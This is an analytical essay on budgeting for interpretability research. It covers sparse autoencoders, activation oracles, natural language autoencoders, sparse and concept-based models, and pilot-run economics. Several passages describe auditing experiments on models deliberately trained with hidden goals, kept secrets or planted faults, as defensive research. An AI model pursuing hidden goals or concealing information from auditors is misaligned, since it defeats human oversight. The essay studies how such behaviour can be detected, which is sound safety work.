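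A linear probe also needs labelled examples, so it can't find something nobody has thought to label. This difference is why McGrath is interested in interpreter models. On The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam added that unsupervised learning, which needs no labels, "often looks worse until suddenly it looks better". He compared it with language models, which for a time did worse than single-purpose systems. The comparison is a reason to keep trying, but we can't use it to tell which methods will eventually improve. A budget holder would need evidence that the gap between unsupervised methods and probes narrows as runs get larger.

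Methods that need less compute can also be used for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found that latents could be used to find errors and accidental patterns in a dataset, but they got similar results by looking at the texts on which a linear probe responded most strongly. So although the question-mark latent was useful to Smith and colleagues, they might have found the same problem another way.

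Auditing exercises are a more realistic test of discovery. One group trains a model to pursue a hidden goal, and other teams try to identify the goal. Smith and colleagues mention auditing as one of the few promising uses of autoencoders. But Marks, who worked on one such exercise, later acknowledged that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording, was a good baseline. He concluded that understanding training data without interpretability was easier than he had thought. Searching the data works only if the auditors have it and the goal left traces there, so an exercise that withholds the data would better test whether looking inside the model helps.

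Marks put more weight on a different use, removing a known fault when no data can isolate it. His example is a classifier that guesses professions from biographies and has learned to rely on gender. If gender and profession are linked in every training example, the classifier can't learn the difference from labelled data, but a person could find the latents about gender and switch them off. Here, too, the simple method of deleting gendered words from the text did well. Marks took this to mean the task was too easy, not that the idea was wrong. A harder version would use a fault that doesn't show up in particular words.

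He also drew a broader lesson from the negative results: if a method unrelated to interpretability can do the task, that counts against the need for interpretability in general, not just against autoencoders. For budgeting, this means that a failed downstream test doesn't by itself show that the field is limited by algorithms, because the laboratory may have chosen a task that didn't require looking inside the model.

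### Gemma Scope as a public good

A large run may be worth much more than its owner gets from it if other people can use the results. Most of the tests above relied on Google's Gemma Scope autoencoders, which cost roughly $230,000 to train by the estimate given earlier. Wu, Kantamneni, Smith, Jørgensen and their colleagues all used them, as did Engels and colleagues for their work on dark matter and Zaher and colleagues for their scaling laws.

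Much of what these researchers learned was about the limits of the autoencoders, but that is still valuable. Gemma Scope has paid for itself if the results stopped even one laboratory from wasting a quarter of a million dollars on a similar run.

Counting the users of a free autoencoder collection would overstate its value. Wu and colleagues said they preferred models with existing autoencoders because this reduced their training costs, so some of the use reflects availability rather than merit. Smith and colleagues suspected that the field had invested too much in autoencoders, and a free collection makes it easier to continue.

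Small omissions limited what people could do with the release. It included autoencoders for Gemma 2 27B but no public list of concepts for them, so Wu and colleagues had to stop at the 9B model. The autoencoders for the chat version of Gemma were trained on ordinary text formatted as user messages, not on the model's own conversations, so Smith and colleagues trained them further. Labels and suitable data would have added to the cost, but without them part of a much larger investment went unused.

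Google followed Gemma Scope with the larger Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. McDougall and Conmy, who worked on it, were among the researchers who had announced earlier that year that basic autoencoder research was a lower priority. These decisions are compatible, because a tool can be worth releasing to others even if its makers no longer expect it to transform the field. Outside researchers have had less than a year to use Gemma Scope 2, so it is too early to judge its value by their results.

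### A ladder of pilots

A laboratory considering a million-dollar run can work up to it through a series of smaller runs, continuing only if the results of each run justify the next. The costs below come from the estimates for Kimi K2 Thinking at $2 per GPU-hour. The stopping rules are suggestions that a laboratory would adapt to its own purpose.

| Cost | What to run | What to compare it with | Stop if |
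|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $30 | The new design on a small open model and on artificial data with known features | An existing design given the same compute | It recovers no more of the known features |
| $2,000 | One layer of the real target model, with a million latents | Probes, prompting and data search on the same budget | It finds nothing useful that they miss |
| $50,000 | Dictionaries of 1, 4 and 8 million latents, followed by an audit for a hidden goal | A second team with $50,000 and no autoencoder | The team with the autoencoder does no better, or larger dictionaries don't help |
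| $1 million | The full run | The best use found for the same money | |

The $50,000 stage trains dictionaries of three sizes because the decision depends on whether more compute helps, which a single run can't show. Training all three on the same stored activations would cost about $45,000. At a cent per label, the remaining $5,000 would pay for labels on only 500,000 of the 13 million latents, so the auditors would have to label latents as they needed them.

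The comparison team needs the same budget because $50,000 can also pay for a lot of probing, data searching and staff time. Otherwise, the laboratory may credit the autoencoder with what any well-funded team would have found without it. Auditors should not know which goal to look for. Several independent audits are better than one because a team can get lucky.

It is best to write down the stopping rule before seeing the result, because a laboratory that waits can easily explain away a disappointing pilot. Smith and colleagues found it unexpectedly hard to know how much to change their minds after a success or a failure, since a method can succeed for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it, and a failure can always be blamed on the choice of task.

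### How much a pilot is worth

Suppose a run costs $1 million and has a 10 per cent chance of producing a result worth $5 million. Otherwise it produces nothing of value. Paying for it straight away loses money on average:

0.10 × $5,000,000 − $1,000,000 = −$500,000

Now suppose a $50,000 pilot gives a positive result in 80 per cent of the cases where the full run would succeed and in 10 per cent of the cases where it would fail. The laboratory does the full run only if the pilot's result is positive.

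- Chance of a yes before a good run: 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08
- Chance of a yes before a bad run: 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09
- Total chance of a yes: 0.17
- Chance that the run is good after a yes: 0.08 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 47%

A good run gains $4 million after its cost, and a bad one loses $1 million. The average value of the plan is:

0.08 × $4,000,000 − 0.09 × $1,000,000 − $50,000 = $180,000

The pilot turns a bad bet into a reasonable one because the laboratory pays for the full run only 17 per cent of the time. More than half of those full runs will still fail.

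All of these numbers are guesses, and the answer is sensitive to them. Each row below changes one number and assumes the laboratory still acts on the pilot's result.

| Change | Average value of the plan |
|---|---|
| None | $180,000 |
| The run has a 5% chance of success | $15,000 |
| Success is worth $3 million | $20,000 |
| The pilot says yes in only 50% of good cases | $60,000 |
| The pilot says yes in 30% of bad cases | $0 |
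| The pilot says yes in 80% of bad cases | −$450,000 |

The last row roughly describes a pilot in which the laboratory counts lower reconstruction error as a positive result. Larger dictionaries reduce error in good and bad runs alike, so this $50,000 pilot provides no information about whether the large run would be good.

The $5 million value assigned to success should include only benefits that cheaper methods can't provide. If a linear probe would provide 45 per cent of the benefit, a successful run would add only $2.75 million, the value at which the plan breaks even.

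A cheap screen before the $50,000 pilot can raise the value of the plan. Suppose the screen costs $2,000, passes 95 per cent of good ideas and half of bad ones, and makes mistakes unrelated to the pilot's. It would then raise the plan's value from $180,000 to about $230,000, mostly because fewer bad ideas would reach the full run. In practice, the gain would be smaller if both stages were wrong for the same reason, which might happen if, for example, an audit task is too easy.

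With the other numbers unchanged, the pilot stops being worthwhile once the chance of success exceeds 50 per cent, because it then loses more by wrongly cancelling good runs than it saves by cancelling bad ones. The example also assumes that a failed run is worthless. If the field learned something worth about $560,000 from each failure, the run would break even without a pilot, although most of that benefit might go to people who did not pay for the run.

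## Which methods could put much more compute to good use?

The best evidence so far that more training gives more useful results comes from language models that describe other models' activations in words. But the published runs are small (one of the best known cost about $20), so nobody knows whether the gains would continue anywhere near a million dollars. Methods that make a language model readable from the start could use far more compute, but so far scale has mainly improved their results on measures of the models' own structure.

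### The argument that scale will win in the end

The strongest case for scale is Balsam's comparison with language models, which lagged behind single-purpose systems before overtaking them. On The Cognitive Revolution, he said he expected interpretability to follow a similar path, although Goodfire was still unsure which techniques would make that happen.

Balsam also wanted unsupervised methods because Goodfire studies scientific models, such as models of genomes, and he considers some of these already superhuman in their narrow fields. If a genomics model has learned a pattern that no biologist has described, nobody can label examples of it to train a probe as an alternative to an unsupervised method.

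An unsupervised method can seem to overtake a probe suddenly even when its progress is smooth. Suppose a probe scores 0.94 at detecting a concept, and an unsupervised method scores 0.70 after a $2,000 run. If every doubling of compute adds 0.02, the unsupervised method catches up after 12 doublings, when a run costs about $8 million. Until then, it loses every comparison. But if the first doubling adds 0.02 and each later one adds three-quarters as much as the one before, roughly the pattern Koriagin and colleagues found for explained variance, all future doublings add only 0.08 in total and the method never catches up. The first few runs would look much the same in both cases.

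The analogy holds only if lowering the training loss keeps improving what people want from the method. Lowering the loss does this for language models, because a model can't predict the next line of a physics solution well without learning some physics. But a sparse autoencoder can lower its loss by splitting a feature it already represents. The method's best possible score also has to be higher than the hand-made tool's, and people have to be able to use the output. A dictionary with 100 times as many latents needs 100 times as many labels, while a larger language model is no harder to prompt than a small one.

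### What a better algorithm is worth in compute

A compute multiplier expresses an improvement in method as an amount of compute. For a chosen level of some metric:

multiplier = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs

In OpenAI's 2024 autoencoders, for example, two changes to training cut the share of dead latents from as much as 90 per cent to 7 per cent. At the same size, the new method therefore produced up to about 9.3 times as many working latents as the old one. To match the new method on this metric through size alone, the old one would need a dictionary up to 9.3 times as large. If compute grows as n^1.65, where n is the dictionary size, that would take up to about 40 times as much compute.

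Switch sparse autoencoders are designed for a similar saving. They divide the dictionary into sections, and a small router sends each activation to one section, so the software computes only that section's latents. With 32 sections, training in the million-latent run on Kimi K2 Thinking would take 16 GPU-hours instead of about 500. Collecting the activations would still take 480, so the total would fall by only about half. For a run with 17 million latents and 18 billion tokens, the total would fall further, from 51,400 GPU-hours to about 4,400. These savings are upper limits, because several sections may have to learn the same feature separately.

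More compute could also go into a better encoder. The standard encoder sets each latent's strength with one weighted sum, but the best strength depends on which other latents are on. A slower search can therefore find better strengths for the same dictionary, though the one Engels and colleagues tried reduced total error only slightly.

Multipliers can't remove the error that remains however large the dictionary is. Under OpenAI's scaling law for 32 active latents, a dictionary of 17 million latents has an error of 0.30, of which 0.20 would remain at any size. A tenfold multiplier allows about four times as many latents, which lowers the error to 0.28, and a thousandfold multiplier lowers it to 0.25. If the target is 0.15, no multiplier is large enough, so the laboratory needs a method with a lower minimum error or one designed for a different goal.

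### Following a computation across layers

A sparse autoencoder shows what is present at one layer but not how the model computed it. McGrath expected clearer results once researchers moved from single layers to circuits, the chains of steps that lead to an output. He suggested that one sign that a latent is a natural unit would be that it takes part in other computations that make sense.

Cross-layer transcoders are interpreter models for this purpose. Each latent reads the activation at one layer and helps imitate the model's computations at that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, researchers can graph the computation by calculating how much each active latent contributes to later latents and to the output.

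Anthropic has used such graphs to study production models. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out two weaknesses. The graphs don't fully explain attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses. The connections between latents are also too noisy to read across prompts, so researchers have to draw a new graph for each one.

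Cross-layer transcoders can use more compute, because the compute they need rises steeply with the number of layers they cover. But the problem with attention comes from their design, so a larger dictionary wouldn't solve it. So far, researchers have used them to trace individual circuits, which doesn't show that larger transcoders are better at a practical task.

### Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

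Parameter decomposition looks for the parts of a computation in the model's own weights. The version in Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, much of it done at Goodfire, writes each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices plus a small remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term is a subcomponent that reads one direction (v) from its input and writes one direction (u) to its output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The aim is for the model to need only a few subcomponents on any token.

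A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is on each token, giving it a value g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a number from g to 1, so it stays unchanged if g is 1 and may be partly or completely removed if g is 0. The model's output should hardly change for any combination of these multipliers, and penalties push the values of g as low as possible.

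Trying every combination is impossible, so the software tries random ones and also searches for the one that does the most damage. For example, suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a total and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so someone using a simpler test would conclude that neither matters. The search would remove only one, which changes the output.

In theory, this requirement also prevents the feature splitting that wastes latents in a sparse autoencoder. Braun and colleagues found less splitting than in transcoders, and a better balance between accuracy and the number of active parts. They also decomposed attention layers and used what they learned to edit how the model predicts emoticons.

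The target model had only four layers and 67 million parameters, while Kimi K2 Thinking is about 15,000 times as large. Every training step has to run the whole target model with several sets of altered weights, so the compute needed grows with the model's size, whereas an autoencoder can be trained on saved activations from one layer. The method has become easier to scale. In 2025, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* advanced it by handling slightly larger models than its predecessor could. In the forum post announcing the 2026 work, also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the method's developers describe it as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but this is a forecast that the largest run described there doesn't test.

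### Language models that answer questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs from copies of the target models. They use one as follows:

1. Run the target model on some text and save its activations v at one layer.
2. Give the copy a prompt with one placeholder for each activation, followed by a question.
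3. At each placeholder, add v to the copy's own early activation h, after rescaling v to the same length as h. The result is h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.
4. Let the copy write its answer.

They trained the copies on about a million examples. Some were questions about the target model's system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text. The rest were questions about which words came just before or after the ones that the activations came from, and any text can supply more examples of this kind without human labels. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion, or $20 and $180 at $2 per GPU-hour.

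The team tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. In one test, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, the target model followed instructions hidden in base64, and the oracle scored 59 per cent against 52 per cent. The oracles had not been trained on activations from models like these. Across four auditing tasks, they matched or beat every other method on three, including methods that only involve questioning the target model.

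More training data helped too. The team added the three kinds of example one at a time, and ten of the twelve combinations of model and test did best with all three. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, the team also trained one oracle on 400,000 examples without the word-prediction task, one on 400,000 examples of all three kinds, and one on the full million. The more varied set of 400,000 did better than the other on most measures, and the full million did best overall.

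This is a gain from scale on a task that matters, which larger sparse autoencoders have mostly failed to provide. But a million examples is only 2.5 times as many as 400,000, so the experiment can't show whether a further hundredfold increase would help.

As *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains, an oracle may answer correctly only because it has reconstructed the original text from the activations, in which case the user might as well have read the text. To check for this, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. On the open models, accuracy was about 5 per cent without oracle training and 14 per cent with the full training set. Accuracy reached 35 per cent on Claude Haiku 3.5, but the amount of oracle training made no clear difference there.

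A more immediate problem is that the oracles often guess wrongly, and they answer even when they have little evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), fine-tuning can also give an oracle blind spots for particular concepts. In an audit, such an oracle could miss exactly what the auditor is looking for. One partial remedy, which uses compute after training, is to ask the same question several times and keep only the answers that mostly agree.

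Later work has changed the methods more than the scale. *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes training on better conversations, using activations from several layers at once, and strengthening the signal at the placeholders. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model, but its training run could include only 288,000 examples. This fits McGrath's view that methods come first, although larger runs are cheap enough here that there is little reason to delay them.

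### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder works like a sparse autoencoder, except that the code in the middle is a passage of English. It doesn't need training questions with known answers, a requirement that limits what activation oracles can learn to report. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents the method as a response to earlier tools whose output was hard to read.

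Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the target model. The first receives an activation h and writes a description z. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimizes:

loss = ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The second copy learns by ordinary training. The first learns by reinforcement learning, where a description earns a higher reward if the second copy can rebuild the activation more accurately from it.

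This loss doesn't require the description to make sense to a person, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the team first trains both copies on summaries of text written by Claude, then penalizes the first copy for drifting too far from its starting style. Training on the summaries alone gives an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4.

Further training raised explained variance to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps added about the same amount, whereas the gains in Koriagin's autoencoders shrank with each doubling. The growth has to slow eventually, because explained variance can't exceed 1. The figures come from different models and layers, so we can't tell from them which method is better at reconstruction.

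Training a natural language autoencoder on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, takes about 3,000 times as much compute per activation as training a million-latent sparse autoencoder on the same model. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a run with 500 steps, 256 activations per step and eight descriptions to compare for each activation. If a description is 200 tokens long, writing it and training both copies of the model on it takes roughly 12 FLOP per parameter per token. The whole run takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or 36 GPU-hours at 150 trillion FLOP per second, which would cost about $75. The real cost would be higher because writing text uses GPUs less efficiently. A run 1,000 times as long would cost at least $75,000, so researchers could spend McGrath's million on this method without inventing a larger design.

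As loss fell during training, the descriptions became more informative about, for example, a user's gender or occupation. This happened on three Claude models, including Opus 4.6. Balsam's argument depends on this kind of link between loss and usefulness.

There is also evidence of practical value. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had decided the user's first language was really Russian, which led the team to faulty training data in which only the questions had been translated into English. In a separate test, AI agents investigated a model with a deliberately planted fault. Agents with the autoencoder did better than the alternatives, and they could succeed without access to the data that caused the fault. Marks's experience with semantic search, which works only on available data, had made this a particularly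 important test. (He is also an author of the new paper.)

The tool helped in the audit, and its descriptions improved as training went on, so a longer run would plausibly give better audits. Measuring audit success at several points during training would be stronger evidence.

The descriptions also contain false details. For a text about a dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that claims repeated over neighbouring tokens are more reliable. They also edited a description to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and converted the difference back into an activation. Adding it to the model changed the rhyme about half the time.

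*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the deeper objection that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without explaining what the activation does, much as a library shelf number identifies a book. If so, longer training might make descriptions better at identifying activations without making them more explanatory. One useful test is whether the descriptions reveal something that the model can't or won't state. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* applies this test to English essays by native speakers of nine languages. To check that the model can't or won't state a writer's native language, the study also prompts it directly for the answer, using 32 wordings.

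### Models with very few connections

With weight-sparse transformers, OpenAI instead tries to train a new model that is simple enough to read. After each training step, the software sets all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remains. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

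Gao, Rajaram and their co-authors trained small models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its error at a fixed level. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

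One circuit determines whether a list in the code is nested inside another. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over the text so far and checks whether the average passes a threshold. If this explanation is right, the average should fall below the threshold in a very long list, and the model should miss the nesting. The researchers confirmed that the sparse model makes this mistake, and ordinary models of similar ability made it too. Few interpretability results pass such a clear test. However, each of the three circuits the team studied in detail took about a day of a researcher's work.

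More compute helps if it is used to train wider models. Wider models were both more capable and easier to interpret when the number of nonzero weights was held fixed. Training the same model on more text also improved prediction, but it generally made the circuits larger and therefore harder to interpret.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, mainly because GPUs are built to multiply whole blocks of numbers and can't easily skip scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues suggest building a series of these models up to the level of GPT-3. Training GPT-3 would cost about $1.1 million at the price and speed used earlier, so training a sparse equivalent would cost $110 million to $1.1 billion.

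More money might not be enough, because the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A more recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still lists this as an unsolved problem. However, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the small models' nonzero weights can be explained one by one, which isn't true of ordinary models.

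Explaining less of a model's behaviour would take less compute. OpenAI's team trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations. When the team changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model switched marks too. The team suggests doing this only for important behaviour such as deception or refusal. So far it has tried the idea on a four-layer model.

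### Models with concepts built in

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has taken this approach much further in size. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model called Steerling-8B. Just before the model chooses its next words, a concept module splits its final activation h into three parts:

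h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for about 33,000 known concepts, which the model learned from labelled text. u is a similar sum over roughly three times as many unknown concepts, which have no labels, and ε is the remainder. The model's final step is linear, so anyone can calculate exactly how much each concept raised or lowered a word's score.

The module makes up about 89 per cent of the parameters in a model of 10 million, but only 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. The list of concepts stays the same size, so the module grows in proportion to the activation width, while the rest of the model grows with its square. Pretraining took about 161,000 GPU-hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. At $2 per hour, that would cost $322,000, most of it for an ordinary language model that a company might have wanted anyway. This excludes the cost of labelling more than a trillion tokens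 with concepts.

Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10 per cent of those of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Guide Labs also trained smaller models with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of compute, and concluded that the module has a small, fixed effect on how performance scales. That comparison is uncertain because the module dominates the smallest models, which makes them look unusually bad and exaggerates how fast the larger ones improve.

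The team defined four measures of interpretability, all of which improved with compute in the smaller models. It then used those models to predict Steerling-8B's results, first from total compute alone and then from model size and training data separately.

| Measure | Better when | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and data | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting known concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
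| Overlap between known and unknown concepts | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Share of the output score that comes from concepts | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between a concept's label and its words (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Madsen and colleagues emphasize that the overlap was lower than predicted from compute, but it was about two and a half times as high as predicted from size and data. The prediction from size and data fitted the smaller models much better.

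The large run also showed that more training could make the largest model less interpretable, a problem that the smooth curves from small models hadn't revealed. The overlap rose sharply in the final third of pretraining, peaking at about 2.7, while the match between labels and words had peaked in the first third. A late checkpoint also failed to respond reliably when the team tried to steer it through its concepts. The team attributes the overlap to its training schedules, including one that hid too much of the text, and the unreliable steering to not having steered the model during training. Both problems may be fixable.

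Three of the four measures closely follow what the training directly rewards, and only the match between labels and words was not a training goal. The share of the output that comes from concepts counts unknown concepts too, so a model could score well while relying heavily on concepts nobody has identified. The module describes only the last step. It can show that a concept about medicine raised the score of a word, but the many layers that activated that concept are as hard to read as before.

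### Where scale has already helped

| Method | Scale tried | What improved with scale | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient sparse autoencoders | Millions of latents | Reconstruction | Mostly the training loss |
| Cross-layer transcoders | Production models | No clear trend on a practical task | Individual circuits |
| Parameter decomposition | 67 million parameters | Untested | Small-model comparisons |
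| Activation oracles | Target of 70 billion parameters, $180 | Finding hidden information | Practical tasks, over a narrow range |
| Natural language autoencoders | Claude Opus 4.6 | Reconstruction and informativeness | Loss and tests of content, plus a separate audit |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Circuit size for a given ability | Simple tasks chosen by the developers |
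| Built-in concepts | 8 billion parameters, 161,000 GPU-hours | Four structural measures | Mostly linked to the training losses |

The most useful next experiment, and one of the cheapest, would be to train activation oracles for an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion examples, then test each on secrets from models it has never seen. If cost grows in proportion to the number of examples, the four runs would cost about $20, $200, $2,000 and $20,000, which together is roughly 2 per cent of McGrath's million. Most of the extra examples would have to come from the word-prediction task, since it needs no labels. If accuracy stopped improving at 10 million examples, the next step would be to find a better training task. If it were still improving at 1 billion, the laboratory running the experiment would have its first good reason to consider a much larger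 run.

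## Is the money better spent on researchers than on a large run?

A million dollars will probably buy more understanding if most of it pays researchers, provided they have access to large models and software that works on them. Small experiments cost so little that two researchers would run out of time long before they ran out of compute. The history of feature absorption, a fault in sparse autoencoders, supports this. One group found the fault with simple probes, another reduced it with a new training method, and their reported training runs probably cost a few hundred dollars in total. A larger run with the old method would have made the fault worse.

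The case for spending on researchers is weaker when the research question is about something only large models do, or when a new idea shows its benefits only at scale.

### How easily one can replace the other

Research needs both people and compute. If a laboratory can easily replace one with the other, it should buy whichever is cheaper. If it can't, it needs both in roughly the right proportion, and extra money spent on only one of them achieves little. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for the research effort F that a company gets from compute K and labour L:

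F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight compute has. Doubling both K and L always doubles F, but the effect of doubling only one depends on σ.

If σ is infinite, the formula becomes F = γK + (1−γ)L. Compute and researchers can then replace each other at a fixed rate, and a laboratory with no researchers could still make progress. If σ is zero, F equals the smaller of K and L, so extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get more compute.

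Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit each of researchers and compute, γ is 0.5, and the laboratory hires ten times as many researchers without buying more compute.

| Elasticity σ | Research effort compared with before |
|---|---|
| Infinite | 5.5 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times |
| 0 | No change |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers would only double the effort. Because γ is 0.5, the table also applies to a laboratory that buys ten times as much compute and hires no more researchers.

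### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 27 observations between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how the companies changed their mix of compute and staff as prices changed. Under the formula, a company that keeps its costs as low as possible will choose:

K/L = constant × (w/r)^σ

Here w is the cost of an employee and r is the price of compute. When the price of compute halves relative to the cost of an employee, the company will use about six times as much compute per employee if σ is 2.58, and the same amount as before if σ is zero.

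Whitfill and Wu got opposite results depending on how they measured compute. Raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which implies a σ of 2.58. But the best models also grew, so an experiment at close to their size became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more large experiments.

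Neither number is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, although that number is one of the inputs whose effect they wanted to estimate. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. They also point out a problem with the first estimate, which is that adjusting for model size should have made no difference if raw compute were the right measure.

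Other researchers have mostly had to assume a value for the elasticity. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) used an elasticity of 1 and tested whether its results depended on that choice. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch, which knew of no good estimate for AI research and cited one from manufacturing instead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) noted that compute for experiments could be a strong complement to research labour, but left a full account of its role to later work.

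Even a good estimate for AI companies might not apply to interpretability, because interpretability experiments are usually much smaller. Testing a new way to train language models may require a training run nearly as large as those used for the best models. An interpretability researcher usually studies a model someone else has trained, and can test an idea for between one dollar and a few thousand dollars.

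Whitfill cites a report that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024, or $1.43 on compute for every dollar of salary. At that ratio, a researcher paid $300,000 a year would have about 214,000 GPU-hours a year at $2 each. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a training method to reduce feature splitting and absorption, reports using 300 GPU-hours for all its autoencoder training. The researcher would have enough compute to repeat that training about 700 times a year.

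How easily researchers can substitute for compute probably also varies between interpretability tasks. Skilled engineers can replace a lot of compute, as Goodfire's did when they cut the compute needed to collect Kimi K2 activations from about 13,000 GPU-hours to 480. But skill can replace only part of the compute needed to find every rare concept in a model, because an autoencoder still has to process enough text for those concepts to appear.

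### A million dollars, spent two ways

Suppose a researcher costs $300,000 a year, including overheads. This is a round figure, and pay varies widely between universities and AI companies. The laboratory can put nearly all its money into one run, or hire two researchers for a year and spend the rest on small runs.

The large run would leave almost no money for studying its results. Balsam said on The Cognitive Revolution that when Goodfire trains an interpreter model for a customer, "that's where the work begins, not where it ends." The run could train autoencoders with 17 million latents on every layer of Kimi K2 Thinking for about $960,000 of the $1 million budget. The remaining $40,000 would pay one researcher for about seven weeks. That researcher would have around a billion latents to study, and labelling them all at a cent each would cost $10 million.

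Two researchers would cost $600,000 and leave $400,000, or 200,000 GPU-hours. That is enough for about 200 one-layer runs on Kimi K2, or more than 650 projects the size of *C²R*, so the researchers' time runs out first. If each of them plans, runs and interprets one experiment a week for 46 weeks, they will complete 92 in the year. These might consist of:

- 80 small tests at $100 each
- 11 one-layer runs on Kimi K2 at $2,000 each
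- one $50,000 pilot that compares three dictionary sizes

Compute costs $80,000 in total. The laboratory would have $320,000 left, so it could hire a third researcher and run 50% more experiments.

| | One large run | Two researchers | Three researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | $40,000 | $600,000 | $900,000 |
| Compute | $960,000 | $80,000 | $96,000 |
| Left over | $0 | $320,000 | $4,000 |
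| Experiments | 1 | 92 | 138 |

A hundred dollars is a realistic budget for a small experiment. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that training an autoencoder on a language model took about 24 hours on one A100, which would cost $48. Training on artificial data takes 15 to 20 minutes on an H100, according to *SynthSAEBench* (2026), and would cost less than a dollar. Testing the autoencoder adds little to the cost. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests, takes a little under two hours per autoencoder on a consumer GPU, plus some one-time preparation.

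Higher pay would change the numbers more than the conclusion. Whitfill and Wu assumed that salary makes up only 40 per cent of total pay at the companies they studied, so a $300,000 salary would mean a total of $750,000. The million would then cover one researcher and $250,000 of compute, which is still far more compute than 46 mostly small experiments would need. (The calculation counts only human labour, and AI agents could change it a great deal.)

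Most small experiments find nothing important, so the number of experiments doesn't measure their value. In the earlier example, a large run had a 10 per cent chance of a result worth $5 million, for an expected value of $500,000. The researchers would match that if their year of work produced one advance worth $500,000. How likely that is depends on how often small experiments lead to better methods. The best-documented case of this is feature absorption.

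### How researchers found feature absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested whether autoencoder latents could identify the first letter of a word. The test is useful because the right answer is always known. They trained linear probes to read the first letter from the activations of Gemma-2-2B, then looked for the latent closest in direction to each probe. No autoencoder identified first letters as well as the probes did.

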